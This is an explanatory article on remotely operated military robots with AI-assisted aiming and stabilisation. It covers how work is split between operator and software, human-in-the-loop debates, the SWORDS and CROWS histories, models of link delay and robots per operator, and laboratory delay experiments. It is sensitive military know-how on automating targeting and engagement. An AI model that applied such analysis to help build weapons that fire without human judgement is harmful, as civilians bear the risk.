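# Remotely operated military robots with AI-assisted aiming and stabilisation

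## How the work is divided between operator and machine

A remotely operated military robot is an uncrewed vehicle, aircraft, boat or gun mount that a person controls from somewhere else by radio or cable. Armies use them to scout, carry supplies, deal with explosives and fight. The operator may be very close to the machine. Lopez (2014), in the US Army article *Remote lethality*, counts even a gunner who sits under armour and works the gun on the roof of the same vehicle as a remote operator.

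Robots differ in how much the operator controls. Under teleoperation, the operator makes each movement by hand. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Supervisory control falls between these two: a person sets goals and intervenes while software carries out the movements. On an armed robot, the software usually handles stabilisation (automatic correction that keeps a camera, weapon or vehicle steady despite shaking, recoil or movement) and assisted aiming, in which it keeps the weapon pointed at a target and a person decides whether to fire.

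### The steps of one engagement

Suppose a platoon sends a ground robot with a machine gun to watch a road. When something moves in the camera picture, the operator or the machine has to detect it and then identify it as a truck, a soldier or a farmer. The robot has to move to a spot with a clear line of sight. The gun has to stay steady while the vehicle rocks and recoil moves the barrel, and it has to point at a target that may itself be moving. The remaining steps are deciding whether to shoot, firing, and checking the result, after which the sequence may start again. Meanwhile, the motors, cameras, radio and computer drain the same batteries, and the robot needs enough charge left to drive home.

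| Step | Manual teleoperation | Assisted remote operation | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator watches the video | Software marks possible targets; operator watches too | Software |
| Identify | Operator | Operator judges, sometimes with a label from the software | Software, using target types that people set in advance |
| Move into position | Operator steers | Operator steers, or sets waypoints for software to follow | Software |
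| Steady | Operator corrects by hand or halts the robot | Software | Software |
| Aim | Operator, with a joystick | Software holds the weapon on a target the operator has marked | Software |
| Decide | Operator | Operator | Software, within limits that people set before activation |
| Fire | Operator | Operator gives the command; software may time the shot | Software |
| Assess | Operator, from the video | Operator, while software keeps the camera on the spot | Software |
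| Keep power to return | Operator watches the gauge | Software tracks the charge and warns; operator turns back | Software |

Real machines rarely fit one column. The US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, or CROWS, has a stabilised mount and fire-control software that let a gunner hit with the first burst from a moving vehicle. But Robert Testa, who led the technical work on remote weapons at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal, described the current stations to Lopez as teleoperated. The term makes sense if it refers to who chooses the target and pulls the trigger, but readers can infer little from it about the other rows.

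### Automation one function at a time

Designers decide separately for each task how to divide the work between operator and machine. A robot can aim by itself while a soldier drives it manually, or it can follow a route by itself while carrying a gun that only a person can aim.

*Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts existing systems by function and lists mobility as the most common use of autonomy, followed by targeting. Armed forces mostly used the mobility functions to complement remote control. Software took over parts of a mission where human judgement added little, landed aircraft where precision mattered, or returned a machine to base when it lost contact.

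Driving on land has been one of the harder functions to hand over to the machine. Air and sea contain few obstacles, so a list of waypoints and simple collision avoidance may be enough there. On land, the terrain varies, and other vehicles and people behave unpredictably. SIPRI found that most self-driving ground systems in 2017 could operate only in areas mapped beforehand. Earlier results had looked more promising, but they came from test runs. *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (National Research Council, 2005) summarises a 2004 workshop at which Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported some 600 kilometres of runs by experimental vehicles, which covered 93 per cent of the distance without help at one site and 96 per cent in an urban area. SIPRI noted that, apart from missiles and guided munitions, the self-navigating systems it surveyed were meant for places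 where no adversary was trying to defeat them.

Holding an aim is a narrower problem than self-driving. Once a person has marked a target, the software has to keep it centred in the picture and correct for movement, which it can do without identifying the object. This probably explains why assisted aiming has spread to cheap machines sooner than self-driving has. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes Ukrainian firms that build recognition and navigation software into small separate modules. The modules fit equipment ranging from FPV drones (small aircraft piloted through an onboard camera) to turrets on ground robots. The same study found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

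### Four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a general framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree.

Detecting a target is gathering information, and identifying it is analysis. Choosing to shoot is the decision stage. Moving, steadying, aiming and firing are action, so a robot can automate most of the physical work of an engagement and leave the decision to a person. Assessing the result means gathering and analysing information again. Power management involves all four stages: reading the charge, estimating how far it will carry the robot, choosing when to turn back, and turning back.

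In these terms, assisted remote operation automates much of the action, some of the gathering and analysis, and none of the decision directly. Aided target recognition, software that marks possible targets in an image for a person to judge, works in the first two stages but affects which targets the operator considers when deciding. If the software outlines three vehicles and misses a fourth, the operator is choosing from a shortened list. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote more generally that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

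Policy tends to classify weapons by who controls the decision stage. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon can track targets, time the shot and home in, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator selected the target. However, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, as Senator Gallego (2026) noted with concern.

### In the loop, on the loop, and one operator for many robots

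Debates about control usually use different terms, which SIPRI takes from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can deliver force only on a human command. It has a human on the loop if it can select targets and deliver force by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Of these two, only a weapon with a human on the loop can fire if the operator does nothing. A weapon with the human out of the loop operates without any human input.

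By 2017, SIPRI had counted 154 systems in which software supported some part of targeting. In 50 of them, the software helped recognise targets but a person decided whether to engage, while 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement. SIPRI could not establish whether another 31, mostly air defence systems, engaged by themselves. The 49 mainly defended ships, bases and vehicles against incoming projectiles. Crews generally supervised them and switched to the automatic mode only when an attack left no time for a human response. The count is poor evidence that autonomy would work for a robot hunting for people along a road, which is a very different task.

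US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 treats the human in the loop as current practice and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the quoted doctrine concerns the future.

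An operator can be in the loop or on it whether running one robot or ten, but more robots make it harder to stay in the loop. Participants in the 2004 workshop heard that the Army wanted autonomy partly for "increased span of control (one on many)", along with better survival, less radio traffic and a lighter supervisory load. They also heard that managing more than one robot at a time strains an operator's capacity and that overload can cause errors. In a US Navy exercise in 2016, SIPRI reports, a single operator supervised 13 boats that together identified, surrounded and harassed another vessel. One person cannot steer 13 boats by hand, so the operator depends on software for the movement. When several boats need attention together, the operator has perhaps a few seconds for each, which makes it tempting to let the software proceed unless the operator objects. Researchers use the term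 "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run without performance falling. It depends heavily on how long each robot can do without attention.

### From weapon stations to SWORDS

Most armed ground robots start from the remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras that a gunner operates from a screen. CROWS combines a daytime camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder with one of several machine guns originally designed for a soldier to hold or stand behind. By 2014 the Army had put it on more than 20 kinds of platform, from the Humvee to the Abrams tank. CROWS could not load or clear its weapon remotely, which is a serious handicap when the crew is a kilometre away rather than sitting underneath. Picatinny's experimental successor could reload or change ammunition in about six seconds with nobody at the gun.

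SWORDS, an earlier attempt, was an armed version of the Talon, a mobile, tracked bomb-disposal robot from Foster-Miller. In the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, a Foster-Miller executive and a Picatinny manager said the conversion took six months and cost about $2 million, and the armed robot cost $200,000. A soldier used a terminal to drive the robot and fire its machine gun, and the robot did not choose targets.

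The blogger jjwiseman (2007) quoted an August 2007 report that weak signals had sometimes kept the robots from receiving orders for as long as eight seconds, and that the machines tended to spin out of control. The engineers changed the robot to ignore any command that did not arrive promptly, required a three-part arming process before it could fire, and added a kill switch in case it behaved oddly. This account is second-hand and the eight-second figure deserves some caution, but the changes address the reported problems. A late command to fire is dangerous because the scene may have changed since the operator gave it.

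Three SWORDS robots went to Iraq in the summer of 2007 and stayed behind sandbags. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that senior Army leaders would not send them on combat missions for safety reasons, and that the manufacturer complained a gun on a tripod would have done as well. Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, said the turret had moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". He blamed hurried development that skipped thorough engineering, and warned that one really bad accident might keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years.

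A soldier made every decision for SWORDS, but the robot still failed to win trust because of a fault in how it moved. The soldier's decisions were only useful if the machine carried them out reliably, and commanders in Iraq evidently judged the decisions and the machine's performance together.

By 2014, according to what Testa told Lopez, his branch could "easily" enable existing weapon stations to aim and engage targets autonomously. He said the main obstacles were doctrine and the sensors and processors of the day, which would give "little or no assurance to what was engaged". He offered no test results, which one would not expect in an Army magazine, but his admission about the sensors and processors makes it unlikely that he was overselling his branch's technology.

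Of the four stages, the technology was ready for action but not for analysis. SIPRI's survey three years later supports Testa's view. Target recognition software compared sensor data with stored signatures, and its false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Sentry guns could recognise a human being but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Recognition has improved since then. People CSIS interviewed in Ukraine said that its range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, but these figures don't measure the rate of mistakes, which was Testa's concern.

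### The case for the middle path, and two doubts

Distance protects the operator. In the U.S. Army's *Robots can stand in for Soldiers during risky missions*, a Foster-Miller representative said of the company's robots, "we'd rather lose one of them than a Soldier". Ukrainian officials told CSIS that removing soldiers from direct combat was their central objective, because Russia has far more soldiers. This is a good argument for any kind of remote operation, including teleoperation without AI assistance.

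Software reduces the skill the operator needs. CSIS reports that people can learn to use uncrewed systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, and that autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that reach their target from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. It also says that the precision is not very high, with users expecting a hit within a "reasonable radius". The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have reasons to favour the technology, and they concern drones rather than ground robots. Even if they are heavily exaggerated, the claim that software helps is believable, because flying a small drone by hand into a moving vehicle over a failing video link is hard, and most conscripts will never become good at it.

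Full autonomy would require even less skill from the operator. The reason to leave the decision to fire with a human is that a person can judge things recognition software cannot, such as whether a man is surrendering, and remains answerable for the shot. CSIS found that humans still made engagement decisions in Ukraine, although the officials it spoke to wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else.

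This division of work depends on a working link between operator and robot. Latency is the time from an event at the robot, through the operator's screen and command, to the robot's response. If it is too long, the operator acts on an old picture and the command may arrive too late to make sense. Testa's target for the video delay alone was at most 250 milliseconds, in which time a gun firing ten rounds a second fires two or three. Jamming, radio interference that blocks or degrades the link, can cut the operator off entirely. The robot then follows its link-loss behaviour, which is whatever its makers have set it to do when it loses contact with the operator. Testa's rule was that a weapon should stop what it was doing and start nothing new. This is safe for bystanders, but Testa recognised that a soldier relying on the gun to stay alive could not have it repeatedly stopping because of dropped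 messages.

The other doubt is how much of the decision the operator really makes. When software has found the target, labelled it and aimed the gun, the operator only has to approve the engagement. People tend to accept a machine's proposals without checking them adequately, which psychologists call automation bias, and a tired operator with several robots to control and a few seconds to decide is under pressure to do so. The "decide" row of the table lists "operator" whether that person studied the picture for a minute or pressed a button because a box had appeared on the screen.

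With terminal guidance, software flies a drone over the last stretch to a target the operator has marked, so jamming near the target matters much less. But the operator has to decide earlier, from further away and with a poorer view, and if the link is lost, cannot call the drone back when a civilian approaches the target.

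## What models predict about delay and the number of robots per operator

The picture on a remote operator's screen is always slightly old. If it is 0.3 s old, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s is already 3 m from where it appears. If the operator then takes 0.2 s to react and the command takes another 0.1 s to reach the robot and have an effect, the vehicle has moved 6 m since the camera recorded it. A man walking at 1.5 m/s has moved less than a metre in that time. A delay that hardly matters for inspecting a suspicious bag can ruin an attempt to follow a truck by hand.

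The radio link causes only part of the delay. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, which collects training data with remotely operated robots, adds up the time the command takes to travel, the time the software takes to process it, the time the robot takes to move, and the time the video takes to come back. If a task needs several parts of the robot to move together, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole movement. A faster gun turret therefore helps little when the driver has to turn the whole vehicle first. Smoothing software also adds delay that designers can easily overlook. The team observed filters that took less than a hundredth of a millisecond to run but made the robot's motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds at some frequencies. Smoothing out an operator's shaky joystick movements may therefore make the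 robot slower to respond.

### Moving and waiting

Some early research on delay studied remote arms rather than vehicles. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block under delays of up to 3.2 s. They concluded that, under certain circumstances, they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements made without one. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) reported that most operators "spontaneously adopted" a strategy of making a movement without feedback, stopping until the picture caught up, and then making the next movement.

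In simplified form, the prediction is:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

If a job takes 10 s without delay and needs five waits, and the reaction time is 0.2 s, the job would take 16 s with a 1 s delay and 26 s with a 3 s delay. Operators may give up continuous control at delays as short as a quarter of a second, depending on the task.

In the Maniformer team's small simulator test, with ten trials per condition, task time rose roughly in a straight line with delay. Bringing a robot hand to a 2 cm target took about 13 s with no added delay, 26 s with 0.2 s and 62 s with 0.8 s, or about an extra minute for each second of delay. Waiting alone is unlikely to explain this increase, because operators would have had to wait out the delay around 60 times in a task that normally takes 13 s. The team reports that operators also overshot the target and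 had to reverse.

Moving and then waiting for the picture works with a block because it stays still, whereas a truck keeps driving during the wait. A ground robot steered this way also has to stop repeatedly, possibly in view of an enemy.

### How fast an operator can correct

Suppose an operator uses a joystick to keep a camera on a moving vehicle. The operator sees how far off the camera is pointing and turns it to close the gap. Let w stand for how sharply the operator corrects: at w = 2 rad/s, the operator turns the camera at two degrees per second for every degree of error. Let T be the total delay, which here includes the operator's own reaction time. The error then changes at a rate of −w times what the error was T seconds ago, and it dies away only if:

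w × T < π/2 (about 1.57)

The limit comes from the timing of the operator's corrections. If the camera is swinging from side to side across the vehicle and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the operator's strongest push comes just as the camera crosses the vehicle. That push carries the camera equally far past on the other side, so the swing never dies out. The corrections damp the swing if the delay is shorter and amplify it if the delay is longer.

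The table uses an assumed human delay of 0.2 s. A video link could plausibly add 0.3 s, and a satellite link can add 1.6 s.

| Added delay | Total delay | Fastest stable correction | Fastest correction without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 7.9 rad/s | 1.8 rad/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 3.1 rad/s | 0.7 rad/s |
| 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 0.9 rad/s | 0.2 rad/s |

An operator working near the stability limit would spend most of the time overshooting the vehicle. Settling on it without overshooting requires w × T to be about 0.37 or less, the limit used to calculate the last column.

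Under this model, the camera trails a steadily moving target by the target's speed divided by w. For a vehicle crossing at 10 m/s and an operator who avoids overshoot, the camera points about 5 m behind the vehicle with no added delay, 14 m behind with 0.3 s of added delay and 49 m behind with 1.6 s. Real operators do better because they notice which way the vehicle is going and lead it. But this fails when the driver brakes or turns, and a driver under fire will probably do both.

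*Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* treats delay as two constraints, a lag and a limit on how quickly the operator can correct. A simple tracking calculation illustrates both, and a real-time experiment with a human operator corroborated it. The two need different remedies. A predictive display, which shows where the robot should be by now, helps with the lag. To keep the control loop stable and prevent wild swings, a designer can filter the signals or give the operator a hand controller that resists fast movements. Both methods work by slowing the operator down, so they are little help with a target that dodges.

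Steering poses a similar problem. In tracking experiments for NASA that were meant to apply to remote ground vehicles, Adams told operators that their knob drove a vehicle and that the trace on the display was a road. The trace combined four waves, the fastest at 16 cycles a minute, or about 1.7 rad/s. According to the model, correction is stable only up to 0.9 rad/s at a total delay of 1.8 s, so an operator who only reacted to errors could not follow the sharpest bends. A driver who can see the road ahead can start turning early, and driving more slowly makes the bends come less often.

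### Moving the fast correction onto the robot

With assisted aiming, software on the robot measures the error in its own camera picture and drives the motors to correct it. The measurement and correction don't cross the radio link, so T includes only the delays on board. If these total 0.05 s, the stability limit rises to about 31 rad/s, regardless of how far away the operator is.

Under supervisory control, delay still makes the operator's commands late, but it can't make them unstable, because the operator is no longer continuously correcting errors. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviewed 30 years of research and described a range of these arrangements, from robots that take over when they touch something to robots that carry out larger parts of the job by themselves.

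Even with assisted aiming, the operator judges the scene from a delayed picture. If the picture is 0.3 s old, the operator takes 1 s to decide, and the command takes 0.1 s to arrive, the gun fires 1.4 s after the moment shown in the picture. Assisted aiming can hold the gun on a truck for that whole time, but somebody running at 5 m/s can cover 7 m, enough to come out from behind the truck and into the line of fire.

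A predictive display can use the commands the robot has received to estimate where the robot will be. It doesn't solve this problem, though, because it can't show a person who came into view after the latest frame. A steady, well-centred picture may also look more current than it is, but the equations don't account for how much an operator trusts a picture.

In this example, most of the delay is the operator's thinking time. Cutting the link delay to zero would save 0.4 s of the 1.4 s total. Making the operator decide faster would easily save more, but it has a drawback that none of the formulas include.

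### From neglect to fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot that can operate without new commands while a signal crosses a slow link can also do so while its operator attends to another robot. The methods robotics researchers had already developed for slow links, such as giving a robot waypoints instead of steering it, therefore also let an operator neglect a robot for longer.

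Olsen and Goodrich start from a curve. After the operator's last instruction, a robot typically becomes less and less effective: it reaches an obstacle, drifts off course or finishes what it was doing. Someone chooses the lowest acceptable level of performance, and the neglect time is how long the robot stays above it. The interaction time is how long the operator needs to put the robot back on course. One robot therefore takes up a share of the operator's time equal to interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time), and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

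fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot has a neglect time of 100 s and an interaction time of 20 s, it needs a sixth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 6. The operator spends 20 s on each robot in turn and returns to the first after 120 s, just as it needs attention again. Under teleoperation, the neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is close to 1.

The formula suggests two ways to run more robots, but they can interfere with each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing the orders might take so long that the operator would end up worse off. An operator can also lengthen the neglect time by driving slowly, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Driving slowly may suit a survey, but it gives the enemy more time to hit a robot crossing open ground.

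Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested these ideas with simulated robots in a maze. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, because some earlier paid participants had made little effort. Each person had 18 robots and had to find ten targets. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots going at once when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when the robots bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots planned a path around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1. Doubling the speed of the simplest robots cut their average from 2.5 to 1.2.

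Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by setting robots off alone and timing them until they got stuck. The results were consistently too high because people stepped in earlier, either when they saw a dead end coming or when they did not trust the robot to sort out a difficulty. People would probably trust real robots even less, since the simulated ones never crashed. A manufacturer's figure for how long its robot can run unattended is therefore, at best, an upper limit on how long a soldier will leave it alone.

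The formula otherwise worked reasonably well, except at very low fan-outs, where racers were busy steering one robot and did little planning. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) note in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the usual model also ignores false alarms. Suppose each robot in the example raises one false alarm per cycle and the operator needs 10 s to dismiss it. The operator's time per robot rises to 30 s, and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3.

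### Adding the time robots spend waiting

In the basic formula, a robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption. A robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but they count that as part of the interaction time. Their version is:

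fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 30 s, the result is 100/50 + 1, so the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.

A slow link has a similar effect. Suppose the operator and the robot exchange ten messages each time the robot needs help, and the link delays each one by 0.6 s. The interaction time rises from 20 to 26 s and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.8, so the operator can handle four whole robots instead of six. Adding the 30 s of waiting lowers the fan-out to 2.8.

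Cummings and Mitchell estimated the waits from an experiment with 12 people, mostly officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Four groups of three people had different amounts of software help, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 s. The average wait was 35 s in a queue and 264 s when the operator had failed to notice a problem. Including the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36 per cent for the group with the veto system and by up to 67 per cent for the other groups.

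More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. When the workload was high, operators using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed problems that had already arisen. These comparisons are fragile because each group had only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising. Still, the biggest loss came from operators not noticing problems, which a faster link or a quicker interface would do little to fix.

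The formula is circular because the time a robot waits in a queue depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is supposed to predict. If each of an operator's six robots waits 30 s and the operator drops three, the remaining three will wait much less than 30 s.

A standard queueing theory calculation, originally for one mechanic looking after several machines, avoids this. The table keeps the averages of 100 s and 20 s but lets both times vary at random (exponentially distributed), with each robot independent of the others.

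| Robots | Operator's time in use | Average wait per call | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 s | 0.8 |
| 2 | 32% | 3 s | 1.6 |
| 3 | 47% | 8 s | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 13 s | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 20 s | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 s | 4.0 |

When one operator controls six robots, they wait an average of 28 s solely because their calls sometimes overlap. That is close to the 30 s in the example, and with this wait Cummings and Mitchell's formula would give about three robots per operator. Yet on average four robots are working when the operator has six, compared with only 2.4 when the operator has three.

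The two answers differ because the formula counts the time a robot waits in a queue as the operator's time, when only the robot loses it. Which answer is more useful depends on what happens to a robot while it waits. If it is carrying water along a quiet track, a half-minute halt does little harm, and six robots get more done than three. If it has stopped in front of a machine gun, the stricter figure is safer. Cummings and Mitchell present their figure as a conservative upper bound, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could run.

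### When every robot calls at once

The basic formula assumes that robots take perfect turns needing help, and the queueing table assumes that they call independently. If all six call at the same moment instead, the first gets help immediately, the second waits 20 s and the last waits 100 s. The average wait is 50 s. With the slow link, the last robot waits 130 s.

Several military robots can need their operator at once for many reasons. A jammer degrades every link in the area, fog blinds every camera, and robots with the same software tend to fail in the same conditions. An artillery barrage might damage several robots within seconds and make the operator take cover. If most of the danger comes in the few minutes when many robots need help, their average wait for the operator is a poor guide to how many robots to give one soldier.

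Scheduling the operator's help well can reduce delays. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, considered robots that can finish their tasks alone but finish faster with help from an operator, who can help only one robot at a time. They proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method finds it quickly in every case as the problem grows. An exact solver took about 8 s for two robots with eight tasks each, and almost five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. Their approximate method handles larger problems much faster. Both methods require knowing in advance how long every task will take, which is a reasonable assumption in a factory but rarely holds in combat.

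*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared rules for choosing which of 100 simulated robots should get human help first. The best rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much return on human effort as the alternatives. Because the robots learned from each intervention, this rule left stuck robots idle early in a run and used the humans' time to teach the others. That makes sense for maximising a fleet's output over a long period, but it makes people who depend on a stuck robot wait. A platoon whose only ammunition carrier is stuck in the open would want a different rule.

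### Utilisation and the 70 per cent mark

Utilisation is the share of total operating time that an operator spends working on a task, including perceiving and thinking. An operator running six robots in perfect rotation has a utilisation of 100 per cent, with no time to rest, answer a commander or deal with anything unexpected.

Cummings and Mitchell write that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. They cite three earlier works, including a 2007 study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain on operators' capacity to supervise autonomous vehicles. In the worked example, four robots in perfect rotation use 67 per cent of the operator's time and five use 83 per cent, so a 70 per cent limit would allow four.

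The 70 per cent figure is an empirical rule of thumb, and nothing in the fan-out formula changes at that point. Queueing theory does give a reason to expect long waits at around that level. If calls arrive at random from many sources, the average wait is the interaction time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the utilisation. With an interaction time of 20 s, the wait is 20 s at 50 per cent, 47 s at 70 per cent and 180 s at 90 per cent. The wait rises more and more steeply, from 37 s at 65 per cent to 60 s at 75 per cent, with no sudden jump at 70. The acceptable wait depends on the task, so the utilisation limit should too.

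Keeping utilisation below the threshold also doesn't guarantee good performance. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it lumps different kinds of work together, and they note that people lose track of a situation through boredom as well as overload. In their own experiment, they recorded a problem as unnoticed only when the operator wasn't doing another task. The waits in these cases were the longest, and they would have counted as spare time in a utilisation figure. A commander who saw a figure of 50 per cent might conclude that the operator could take on two more robots, even though the operator was already missing problems.

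### What the formulas leave out

The numbers used in these models have so far come mostly from experiments in comfortable rooms. Cummings and Mitchell's participants earned $10 an hour and did two 30-minute sessions. None of Olsen and Wood's early test drivers worked for more than two hours. A drone or ground-robot operator near a front line may be cold, short of sleep and afraid of the artillery that the robot's radio signal could attract. Under those conditions, interaction times probably get longer and operators probably miss more, but the formulas can't predict by how much. Researchers would have to measure these effects, and they can't ethically reproduce the fear in an experiment.

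An enemy poses a more serious problem for the theory, because robots then no longer call for help at random. If the enemy can tell that one person is running six robots, it makes sense to threaten several at once, or to distract the operator with one and attack another. Jamming the link just before an assault would lengthen every interaction when the calls arrive together. Queueing averages assume that nobody is deliberately causing delays, but an intelligent enemy will look for the worst case, in which the last of six robots waits 100 s or more.

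The formulas also measure how quickly an operator deals with a robot, not how well. If the interaction time in the worked example falls from 20 s to 5 s, the fan-out rises from 6 to 21. The result is the same whether a better display lets the operator grasp the situation in a quarter of the time or the operator has stopped looking for civilians and approves whatever the software has marked. Olsen and Goodrich leave the choice of performance measure to whoever applies their framework, and for an assault they suggest counting "targets destroyed and losses taken". On that measure, an operator who approves every target without checking might well score higher than one who checks.

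## Laboratory experiments on delay and software assistance

Researchers usually measure how much delay harms performance by having volunteers steer a robot, often a simulated one, and holding back their commands for a set time. To measure how much assistance helps, they keep the delay constant and vary how much the software does.

### Driving with up to half a second of delay

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, as quickly and accurately as they could. The volunteers, aged 23 on average, practised without delay and then drove under six delays from 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 ms. The researchers recorded the robot's average speed, its distance from the ideal path and the drivers' brain activity.

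As the delay grew, drivers slowed down and strayed further from the path. The researchers compared each delay with the next and found the first statistically significant change in both measures between 200 and 300 ms. Shorter delays may still impair driving, because a small effect could easily go undetected with only ten drivers. Chen and colleagues also don't report the order in which drivers experienced the delays, so practice or tiredness may have influenced the results.

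A cap of 32 scalp electrodes recorded the drivers' brain activity. With more delay, slow (theta) and fast (beta) waves at the front of the head grew stronger, while alpha waves further back grew weaker. Earlier research links this pattern to mental effort. The changes first became significant between 100 and 200 ms of delay, before driving had measurably suffered. Drivers probably compensated by working harder. If so, an operator whose driving looks fine at 200 ms may already have less attention to spare for a figure at the edge of the picture.

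Chen and colleagues found no significant change in speed or brain activity between 400 and 500 ms, and concluded that drivers had reached the limit of their mental resources. But the estimated fall in speed over that interval was still about 60 per cent as large as the fall between 200 and 300 ms, and ten people are too few to tell a smaller drop from none. They also suggest 400 ms as a maximum allowable delay, although in their data both speed and accuracy had already fallen at 300 ms. That maximum might be acceptable for a supply run on an empty track, but it seems lenient for driving past people.

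### Stationary and moving targets

*ExtremControl* (2026), a paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Carnegie Mellon University, includes tasks in which the object moves. Cameras track an operator's body movements, and a humanoid robot copies them. The researchers added delay by holding the operator's movements in a queue, and ran ten trials of each task at each setting.

| Approximate delay | Table-tennis balls returned | Time a ball stayed balanced on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
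|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

When the delay rose from 50 to 200 ms, the operator returned three-quarters fewer balls but was only a third slower at stacking cubes. A late correction can still work in stacking because the cube stays in place. A ball travelling at 3 m/s moves 15 cm in 50 ms, roughly the width of a paddle, and 60 cm in 200 ms. The operator can partly compensate by anticipating the ball's path, but at 200 ms has to anticipate four times as far ahead as at 50 ms.

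With ten trials, the drop from eight returns to two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from eight to six could well be. The cube-stacking times varied by 2 to 4 s at each setting, so even the slowdown of 2.5 s is uncertain. The balancing result is more certain, since cutting the delay from 100 to 50 ms doubled the time the ball stayed on the paddle.

The Maniformer team's simulator test varied target size as well as delay, using stationary targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that delay had an especially pronounced effect in fine tasks. This makes sense because a hand that drifts 3 cm past the centre is outside a 2 cm target but may still be inside an 8 cm one.

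The Maniformer operators had trouble perceiving a total delay below about 100 ms, and cutting it further saved little time. This fits the brain measurements, which first changed significantly above 100 ms. But the balancing ball shows that delays below 100 ms can still matter. A 100 ms delay may be short enough for picking up a stationary object but too long for something that rolls, dodges or falls.

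The experiments suggest that delay harms performance more when the target is smaller or faster, so it makes little sense for a military specification to set one acceptable delay for a whole robot.

Delay can also add a fixed amount of time to simple tasks that even a skilled operator cannot avoid. The Maniformer team found that every 100 ms of delay in the gripper added about 200 ms to picking up and placing an object, because the arm has to wait for the gripper to close and then wait again for it to open.

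*ExtremControl* estimates from published videos that other teleoperated humanoids moved between about 180 and more than 700 ms after their operators. It attributes part of the lag to motor controllers that receive only a target position. These controllers damp all movement to prevent wobbling, including the movement the operator wants. Also sending a target velocity cut the lag by about 70 ms. These figures measure the delay between the operator's hand movement and the robot's, so a real remote link would add the time the picture takes to return.

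### Help with driving

In shared control, the operator and the software steer at the same time. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this in a simulated disaster site about 24 m across. Three expert operators drove from one point to another with a 1 s delay on their commands and a camera that sent 2.5 frames a second. Before each run, the experimenter placed extra obstacles at random. Each operator drove four times without the software's help and four times with it, for a total of 12 runs in each condition.

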